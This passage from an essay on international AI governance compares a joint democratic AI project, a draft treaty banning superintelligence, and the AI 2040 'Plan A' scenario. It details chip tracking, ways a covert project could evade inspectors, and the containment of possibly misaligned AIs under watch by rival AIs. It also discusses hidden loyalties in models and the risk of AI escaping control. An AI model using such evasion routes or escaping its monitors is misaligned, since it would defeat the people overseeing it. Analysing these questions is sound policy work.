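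### The view from Beijing

A project limited to democracies could look to Chinese leaders like an American bid for dominance with more money and more allies. It would bring the main chip suppliers together, aim for a decisive lead and cut off countries that refused its terms. Combining national projects would reduce the number of competitors, which is safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it would not end the rivalry between the United States and China and might make it worse.

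MacAskill tries to avoid this by inviting China to join. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier, and would let Taiwan invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". But China would have to buy its votes from the 23 percent on sale. Even if it bought them all, it couldn't block a two-thirds decision alone, because the nine founders together hold 67 percent, just enough to pass one without China.

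If China stayed outside the project, it could receive a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty. These terms are better than Aschenbrenner's because several governments would make the promise, and some of them could obstruct an American attempt to break it. But China would have to stop training its largest models first, and the United States could veto any vote to enforce the promise.

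Supporters can answer that including China as an equal would probably keep the United States out, and that a project under the United Nations could stall in the Security Council. MacAskill accepts that his version is less legitimate than a UN project and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. A more reassuring offer would let Chinese inspectors into the data centres and give China its own means of stopping a violation. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project, but a right to inspect and interrupt it would not let China direct what the AI does.

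### Why the United States would join

MacAskill argues that the leading country would have reasons to share the project, even though it could keep everything by refusing. Partners would provide researchers, a secure supply of chips, and part of the funding for training runs, the largest of which he expects to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets, or build a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

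American leaders would weigh these reasons differently depending on what they expected from AI. If they expected it to be about as important as electricity, cost-sharing would matter most, but American companies have so far raised enormous sums without foreign governments. If they expected an intelligence explosion, they would have more to gain from building it alone, but their allies would also be more frightened and more willing to carry out threats. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to expect something like electricity.

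For this reason he asks little of the United States, which would run the project day to day and share control over only a few decisions. This makes the plan easier to accept but less useful as a protection. Any real limit on the United States, such as a kill switch it couldn't disable, gives it another reason to stay out.

MacAskill therefore wants other democracies to form a coalition first and then negotiate with the United States together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, go further and propose that mid-sized economies build competitive models without the United States or China. They argue that these countries otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind those that use it. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other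 than the United States and China, and the Blueprint proposes attracting some of them home and pooling computing power.

A successful joint project would give its members an alternative supplier of AI and some bargaining power. It would also add another competitor to the race, unless its members agreed to give it up in exchange for a real share of control over a project run with their competitors. For now, their strongest leverage comes from the supply chain, and they would have to use it before the United States had enough chips to build AGI without them.

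## A treaty that forbids building superintelligence

A joint project would still give someone control of superintelligence, but a treaty against building it would prevent that for as long as the treaty held. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft of such a treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They believe nobody knows how to align superintelligence with human aims, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far too high to accept.

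The treaty has no end date, unlike plans for a fixed-length delay, and the halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had years of proven success and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. The treaty would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

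### What the treaty would forbid

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The Council could act only when both agreed. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Either country could veto that body's decisions.

| Activity | Rule |
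|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ calculations | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² calculations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training below 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Must be in a declared and monitored site |

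These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and by mid-2025 developers had made 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using those models. Most comparable proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight of them, lists one ban that starts at 10²⁵ calculations and two that start at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous.

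The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own a cluster that size. It could perform 10²² calculations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers build more capable AI with the same chips. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments could not fund, publish or teach research in these categories. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

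### Tracking, gathering and checking the chips

Inspectors would record every new AI chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and testing until a declared data centre installed it. This looks feasible today because few companies make the essential parts, and only three make high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips would currently be too large and complex to build. Any factory whose output inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips, including those in China's domestic industry.

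Governments would then have to account for the chips that already exist. Owners would report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with sales records. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners, while smaller clusters would move into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest covered clusters, although the treaty's text gives countries only 120 days.

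Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors have to know what they are being used for. At first, inspectors would rely on simple methods: people in the building, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of electricity use and network traffic. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so slow cables can largely prevent training while still allowing models to run. If these measures didn't give enough confidence, the operator would have to switch the chips off, which is easy to check.

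Less intrusive methods are mostly still research:

- **Sealed areas on chips.** Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what ran there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as needing more research before regulators could depend on it for AI chips. It also requires trust in the manufacturer, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out, so Beijing would have to trust Nvidia and Washington would have to trust Huawei.
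- **Mathematical proofs of what a chip computed.** These need no trust in the hardware, but they are expensive to produce. Cheaper checks give only statistical evidence.
- **Recording all traffic.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that computes a short code from all the data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data and check it against the code, so an operator could not secretly send out the results of undeclared work. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.
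- **Measuring electric current.** *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to test whether declared work can be checked from the current the chip draws. A treaty would have to cover millions of chips.

Scher and colleagues think on-chip controls that could resist a determined government are two to five years away. Until then, the treaty would need foreign inspectors inside some of the most valuable buildings in the United States and China.

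### Finding sites nobody has declared

Hidden sites are the weakest point. Analysts using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists.

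Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with as many as 100,000 H100s, though doing so would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers at finding sites, but nobody outside the agencies knows by how much.

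Whistleblowers may expose secret projects that satellites can't detect, so the treaty would offer them and their families asylum. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests also paying them, citing an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find covert projects, and both are available now. Both would probably work better in countries where employees can safely contact foreigners, which would make American cheating easier to discover than Chinese cheating.

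### How better algorithms weaken the limit

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a limit on training works only if dangerous models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor and models below the limit are harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

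If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ calculations today, a government willing to spend a year doing it in secret would need about 32,000 H100s. This assumes that each H100 runs at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the rate the drafters use, and so performs about 3.1 × 10²² calculations a year. The number of H100s needed halves each time algorithms become twice as efficient.

| Doublings in efficiency | Calculations needed | H100s for a one-year run | Years, at a threefold gain a year | What inspectors would be looking for |
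|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 0 | A site satellites can usually find |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 1.3 | A site satellites may miss |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 3.2 | A building with a hospital's cooling |
| 8 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 125 | 5.0 | Little more than a shipping container |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10²³ | 31 | 6.3 | A training run below the treaty's ban |
| 11 | 4.9 × 10²³ | 16 | 6.9 | A cluster nobody has to declare |

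In this example, the 10²⁴ limit remains legally in force for more than six years, but satellite monitoring becomes unreliable after just over a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly three doublings of efficiency at once.

The Technical Body could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually cover home computers. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is their main reason for restricting research. If the restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of its present rate, eleven doublings would take about 69 years instead of seven.

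It is uncertain whether countries could enforce a ban on frontier AI research. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut effort on this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal work. But he reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the innovations in two leading models. A cluster that small would be legal and, he thinks, practically undetectable. Researchers need far more chips to find out which ideas still work at a large scale, and inspectors could bar declared sites from using methods not on an approved list. A secret project would then have to do its large-scale training on hidden chips as well.

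AI that can do research makes a treaty harder to verify. The draft treaty concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a stolen or existing model, but hardly any human experts who might reveal it. Inspectors would have to check how models were being used, as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

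A cheat could also split the work among many small sites. In the example, the 1,000 H100s could be spread across 63 sites with at most 16 chips each. This would be illegal because the treaty counts chips working together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would have to detect the connection. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, but warns that skilled adversaries might disguise the traffic.

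### Violators, outsiders and countries that leave

A member that suspects a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right, but none has ever used it.

Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could also stop them from renting chips abroad. If any country, whether or not it had joined the treaty, seemed to be working toward superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it had targeted and what would make it stop, and could not use the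 attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

Such a treaty resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that countries agree on limits instead of guessing what a rival will tolerate. That should reduce misunderstandings, but it doesn't make attacking a nuclear power much safer, because a promise not to retaliate is hardest to keep just after being bombed.

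A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its covered chips and chipmaking equipment or put them under the Council's control. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

A large power might expel the inspectors and start training on the chips it had already declared. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ calculations in about four months, and a site as large as Colossus 2 could do it in about ten days. Baruch worried in 1946 that a country seizing an atomic plant would give the others only a year's warning. The drafters estimate that destroying the chips and the factories could give the world a decade or more of warning, but they accept the risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Other options in the draft include American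 and Chinese kill switches in each other's data centres, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and moving important sites to third countries.

### Whom a ban would leave in control

The treaty's greatest strength as a protection against domination is that, if it worked, no state could use superintelligence to control the others, whatever the leading country's intentions. Governments would also have less reason to race, since the winner would not be allowed to keep what it gained.

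As long as the Council had only two members, the treaty would give the United States and China authority over everyone else's AI. Both would have to approve any training run above 10²² calculations in any member country, and any sale of chipmaking equipment. India, for example, could not build up an advanced chip industry with foreign machines without their consent. The two could amend the treaty by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. The draft allows the Council to expand but gives no country a right to join it.

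The two would also help decide their own cases. The Council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, and the draft does not bar a member from voting when the suspected site is its own. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada, and China one in Inner Mongolia. The same rule applies after an attack. If China bombed a Brazilian data centre and the Council reviewed whether the attack was justified, China could veto a finding against itself. Brazil would have the same legal right to attack a Chinese site, but could not realistically use it.

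Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power already lies. They expect the United States and China to watch each other with their own intelligence agencies, and the Technical Body would have to give both countries all its information. That could work between them, since each can threaten to leave or retaliate, but it does little for countries that depend on the Council to protect them. A modest improvement would be to suspend a member's veto when its own conduct is in question and give several middle powers votes on inspections. The United States and China might refuse, but these changes would require them to give up much less than a plan to share superintelligence would.

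China would gain the most in status because it would have the same veto as the United States. The United States would give up its lead, so it has the stronger strategic reason to refuse, unless it fears losing control of AI more than it values winning. Middle powers would lose the chance to build advanced AI, although few of them have much of a chance now. In return, they would no longer have to fear a great power with superintelligence. A country like Brazil would still be dominated by two powers with today's AI, though that is probably better than being dominated by one with superintelligence.

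The controls could also strengthen governments against their own people. Scher's list of 28 ways to verify limits on research includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, and he warns that governments could misuse such methods for political repression. The drafters answer that if superintelligence is built on the present course, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. An earlier paper by two of them, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), is less favourable to a ban. It rates the risk of permanent bad government as medium under a halt, the same as under light regulation of private companies, and as high only for an American national project.

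### The public case and its critics

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Supporters point out that societies tolerate only far smaller risks from nuclear power than the 10 percent chance of extinction that many experts give for AI. A ban would also slow job losses and the spread of dangerous tools, so people who doubt that AI will escape human control might still support one.

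The 2026 findings about hidden sites and automated research make this case more urgent, because a government that waits for clearer proof of danger may no longer be able to enforce a ban. The same findings also give opponents reason to doubt that a ban could last for decades.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, raised many of the objections to this kind of control in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), several months before the draft appeared. He accepts that AI might one day require global governance but sees no political path to it. He thinks each country has a right to decide how to use AI within very wide limits, and doubts that anyone could police even those limits without worldwide surveillance. He adds that controls on hardware tend to expand. American restrictions on selling chips to China began narrowly in 2022, and within little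 more than two years the government was trying to regulate large data centres around the world. He also thinks monitoring devices in chips would create a security weakness that spies could exploit.

Ball proposes that governments license private organisations to set safety standards and audit AI developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless or dishonest. Several organisations would compete. If one became too lenient, the government could revoke its licence, which would end the protection for every developer it had certified.

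Ball's proposal could improve safety at American companies without requiring anything from China. But it wouldn't stop a government from seeking superintelligence, and a company that preferred to race could stay out. Ball replies that national rules that work would make international cooperation easier later. The drafters think that cooperation may then come too late, and that better defences would not make up for its absence. Ball's doubts about surveillance and political will are well founded, but his proposal offers other countries no protection from domination.

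### What the world would give up

A ban would also delay any benefits of superintelligence, as the drafters concede. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the main disadvantages of a halt. People could still use existing models and develop AI for particular purposes, but a ban would delay any cure that only a far more capable system could find.

How long a ban on superintelligence would be worth keeping depends on how much of the risk it removes. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, but that building it now carries a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected death toll from building it now would be 800 million, and each year of delay would mean 30 million deaths that it could have prevented. A ban that removed the whole risk would be worth keeping for up to about 27 years.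 If it removed only half the risk, because some country might cheat or alignment research might stall, the limit would be about 13 years.

These figures count only people alive today. On that basis, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would accept a ban of less than three years. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer ban, since extinction would prevent all of those lives and a delay would not. The burden would also fall unevenly, because people in countries with poor health care might gain the most from better AI. They would have no vote on the Council that decided when to lift the ban.

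## AI 2040's Plan A: delay, open research and exposed computing power

Scher and colleagues would ban superintelligence with no end date. *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes delaying it until about 2040 and using the time to let other countries catch up with the United States. The proposal, called Plan A, is by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the group. In its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, the group forecast that a race between AI companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

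Plan A is a recommendation, but the team also tries to predict what would happen if governments adopted it. They think most AI policy proposals fail when somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they work, so they tested their own this way. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders in the story make only good choices, while other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The story can therefore be used to test whether China would accept the offer, but not whether the United States would make it.

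### The deal of 2029

In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new president has five options:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down, publish research and let others catch up |
| B | Slows down a little and sabotages Chinese projects to stay ahead |
| C | Uses up a few months of its lead on safety while still racing |
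| D | Races as fast as it can |
| S | Shuts down the development of new models |

Plan C is close to Aschenbrenner's strategy, and Plan S is close to the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted. In the team's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because Washington won't let Beijing check that the United States is keeping its promises.

In Plan A, American officials have seen enough alarming incidents to want a slowdown, but fear that China would overtake them if they slowed alone. Chinese leaders share many of these worries. They are also behind in the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

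The two governments first take joint control of the chips, much as in the draft treaty. Chip companies may sell only to licensed customers, and existing chips move into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he expects this to look less like a signed treaty than like American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when their staffs coordinated constantly while the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

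Data centres that serve customers would stay private, but those that train models would publish their logs. Anyone could then see a model's design, how its developers trained it and what values they tried to give it. This would make it very hard for a company to build a hidden loyalty into its AI. Competitors could also copy the company's methods, which AI 2040 intends. It expects dozens of companies in several countries to reach the frontier.

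The United States would therefore give up its secrets and, in time, its lead in models. China would have to let American auditors into its data centres and publish its own training research, which may be harder for a secretive government than for an open one. Under these terms, neither country could start an intelligence explosion alone.

### Raising the ceiling together

Under the deal, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train increasingly capable models from the early 2030s, subject to a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China would raise at the same time and by the same amount. Most of the progress would come from more compute, because governments would hold back improvements in algorithms.

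Under Plan A, AI development would pause in the mid-2030s at systems that match the best human experts in nearly every profession. AI 2040 says people could contain such systems even if the systems were somewhat misaligned. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, guards would search anyone leaving the building, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause would come before one exists.

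The contained AIs would then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve it in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue.

Even during this slowdown, the economy in the story grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. Growth that fast could let one country dominate. Alexander calculates that if the United States grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy would become nine times larger relative to China's within ten years. The members would therefore cap growth at one doubling a year, using tradable limits on compute. However, a common cap would keep existing proportions the same, so a country that began with a hundredth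 of America's compute would still have a hundredth after ten years of doubling, unless the deal reallocated some compute.

Around 2040, once people were very confident that the AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human governments would still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence would follow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that he, the critic Richard Ngo and the team would all prefer a slower handover than the story's. Alexander imagines countries or companies giving their AIs different values and the AIs bargaining over any conflicts. Under that arrangement, a country without its own AI would have little to bargain with.

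### What other countries get

Alexander describes the remaining countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He thinks the plan could work without them because none of them can do much with AI. He calls their inclusion a nice gesture.

Plan A underestimates the countries that make the chips. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage, and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access. They could reasonably ask for a vote on the ceiling before agreeing to let Washington and Beijing license their customers.

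Plan A would still treat middle powers better than a ban run by two countries. It would let a Brazilian company build a model as good as any in the world, while the draft treaty would forbid this. But the plan would share the technology much more widely than control over it, because Washington and Beijing would decide how good the best models could be.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A long slowdown creates a danger that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". While governments hold back AI research, the world keeps building data centres. If the deal then collapsed, everyone could resume the race with, by Kokotajlo's estimate, ten or a hundred times as much compute, and the intelligence explosion would be faster than the one they had avoided.

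AI 2040 proposes letting rivals destroy whatever compute a country has added since the deal. The United States and China could each hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. They could also build these data centres close to each other's borders, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could destroy the American sites without attacking American soil and, ideally, without killing anyone. Everybody would know in advance which buildings were at risk and why, which would not be true of sabotage without an agreement.

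Exposure is supposed to preserve the deal by removing the reward for leaving it. A government that expelled its inspectors and started racing would immediately lose the machines it needed to race. Both it and its rival would go back to roughly the compute they had in 2029.

How thorough the destruction would have to be depends on how long the deal has lasted. Suppose compute doubles every year, which is slower than its present pace of about once every seven months. Taking the stock at the start of the deal as 1, the totals would be:

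| Years into the deal | Total compute | Share to destroy to get back to 1 | Compute left if 5% of the new stock survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 8 | 87.5% | 1.35 |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 52 |

In the first few years, missing a few sites would hardly matter. But after ten years, a country that saved one new chip in twenty would have about fifty times the compute it started with. The method would have to become almost perfect just as people came to depend on the machines for nearly all their income. This dependence would make leaders very reluctant to break the deal, but equally reluctant to punish a small violation, because the punishment would ruin both economies.

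Friedman argues that exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. The sites are meant to be easy targets, unlike nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, and a false alarm could lead to their destruction. His objection is strong on false alarms but weaker on deliberate attack. If China destroyed the American sites in Mongolia, the United States could still destroy the Chinese ones in Canada, so China would gain nothing by striking first. But China would gain a great deal if it had already disabled the American kill switches or secretly moved its chips elsewhere, so the arrangement's stability depends on how confident each side is that it can still retaliate.

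The plan also needs countries willing to host data centres that could become military targets. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily hit them there. Mowshowitz thinks enough money would overcome this opposition. Hosts might also seize the sites, or threaten to, which would give Canada and Mongolia more power than the plan seems to intend.

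If the agreement collapsed, only the progress on chips could be reversed. The United States would again have most of the world's compute, but it would have permanently given up its secrets in return for a promise about hardware, because China would keep everything it had learned from years of published American research.

### Hidden chips and a deal that decays

The team estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent of its stock and used it for the most dangerous AI it could build, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. China can now use the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, including those it rents abroad, so 1.5 percent would be about 69,000, slightly less computing power than Huawei's data centre at Horinger has.

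Better algorithms could make that hidden cluster far more dangerous. If they kept improving threefold each year, as they do today, after five years its 69,000 chips would do the work of 17 million at the start, more than three times the computing power China can use now. If the deal held the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, they would do the work of about 256,000. Slowing the spread of better algorithms therefore matters more than finding the last few chips, and open research makes that spread harder to slow.

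Inspectors would also need equipment that doesn't yet exist. Alexander says it could be ready in one to two years, and 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. But Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. He doubts that governments could go from early prototypes to accounting for nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years.

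According to Friedman, the supplements also give a chance of about 48 percent that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 6 percent a year, and a 25-year deal would have only about a 20 percent chance of surviving intact. The risk of such a failure is the team's main reason for preferring Plan A to an indefinite shutdown. Alexander points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A longer wait also makes it more likely that a secret project succeeds, or that dangerous AI needs only the hardware of a university laboratory.

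The risk of a treaty collapsing might be highest while governments are still installing inspectors, and fall as the treaty becomes routine. Plan A could also be more fragile than a ban, because it keeps changing the economy and the balance of power. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a team member says that a shutdown is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

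Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He thinks AI is more likely than not to escape human control if the present race continues. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts the plan would work as written, because he expects people and AIs studying alignment together to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down.

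### What open research would spread

Publishing AI methods does most to prevent domination when other countries have the chips to use them, and is least dangerous when terrorists and secret projects lack those chips. Plan A tries to meet both conditions by publishing the research while guarding the trained models and licensing the hardware. It would also confine the fastest AI-driven growth to monitored economic zones, partly to keep anyone from turning new medical technology into weapons.

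This works only while powerful AI needs a lot of hardware. A commenter under the launch post argues that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest machines. If they published the method, inspectors could not withdraw it. The commenter would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and make sharing it a crime, as the United States already does for some work on radar and nuclear weapons.

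Kokotajlo's team replies that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and check developers' safety claims, though they are open to stricter rules if there is political will for them. Another commenter argues that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the efficient method and either could use it in secret. Keeping it from everyone else would then give those two governments the power that Plan A is supposed to spread.

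Openness may slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can copy at once. But even the commenter who favours secrecy points out that Google published the transformer freely, and that most technical progress over the past two centuries came from people sharing what they found. The most defensible compromise is probably to publish what outsiders need to detect hidden loyalties and unsafe training, while allowing exceptions for methods that sharply reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI. Whoever decided which methods qualified would gain considerable power.

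Kokotajlo worries less about misuse. He expects well-funded defenders with better AI to beat most criminals, though biological weapons may be an exception because one effective pathogen could be enough. This is a reason to keep some biological research out of the published logs, even if everything else is open.

### Dozens of equals

Without its lead, America would also lose the extra time that Aschenbrenner wanted it to use for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, enmity between teams is high and skill matters moderately, the chance of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 94 percent with 30, because the best two of 30 would usually be almost level.

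Plan A would create very similar conditions, with many closely matched competitors and all their research public. While the deal held, the shared ceiling would stop them from racing, so the model wouldn't apply. If the deal collapsed, destroying the new chips would not bring back the small group of leaders, because dozens of companies would know how to build the most advanced AI. The compute left to each country would limit how many of them could race.

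If governments disagreed, for example because Korean and American testers differed on whether a model had passed the ceiling, the plan would give them few options between talking and threatening to destroy data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, gives reasons to expect that attempting the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. He thinks that even open research and mutual exposure, with governments handling everything else case by case, would be a significant improvement.

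The plan leaves the ceiling to the United States and China, perhaps because two governments could agree on one more easily than thirty could. But that brings back the problem of authority. As a compromise, the two could propose changes, and a large group of other members could block an increase but not force one. This would give smaller countries some protection against a reckless decision without requiring thirty governments to agree on every step.

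### Why Washington might refuse

The plan depends on several beliefs that many people reject, most importantly that companies will probably build superintelligence within ten years and that it could escape control. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose Plan A, because it would then have real drawbacks and no real benefit.

American leaders could share these beliefs and still refuse the deal. Suppose they value winning the race safely at 100, an equal place under the deal at 70 and a catastrophe at 0. If the deal carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, it is worth about 60 to them, so they should accept only if they think their chance of winning safely is below 60 percent. If they valued an equal place at only 50, the threshold would fall to about 43 percent. China is behind and might put its own chance at 20 percent, so it would gain from the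 deal in either case. Whether the United States agrees depends mostly on how confident its leaders are that they can control what they build.

Friedman likewise argues that access to American methods and time to catch up are what would attract Beijing and what Washington would find hardest to accept. He adds that Chinese leaders might prefer a weaker AI industry that the Party controls to a stronger one that foreigners inspect. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private owners to cooperate, and the Senate to approve any formal treaty. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the politics to a fairy tale. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the team aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would build on it.

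The team doesn't expect its plan to prevail. Friedman reports that individual members gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance, while 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo had revised his estimate by the time he appeared on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast. The day after publication, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the team was still very uncertain about the best strategy and would like others to write equally detailed scenarios for competing plans.

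Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies should also slow Chinese ones. The United States could therefore begin without a treaty or foreign inspectors, and would lose less of its lead than it usually would in a pause. But this argument weakens as Chinese developers become more independent.

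Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities, limited inspections of civilian data centres and some relief from export controls in return. Greenblatt says that even a partial version of Plan A could achieve quite a lot if it kept verification and very strong transparency. But a version without the exposed data centres and a fairer division of compute would leave the United States with most of the world's chips and other countries with no new way to restrain it.

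## Talks and proposals at the United Nations and between Washington and Beijing in 2026

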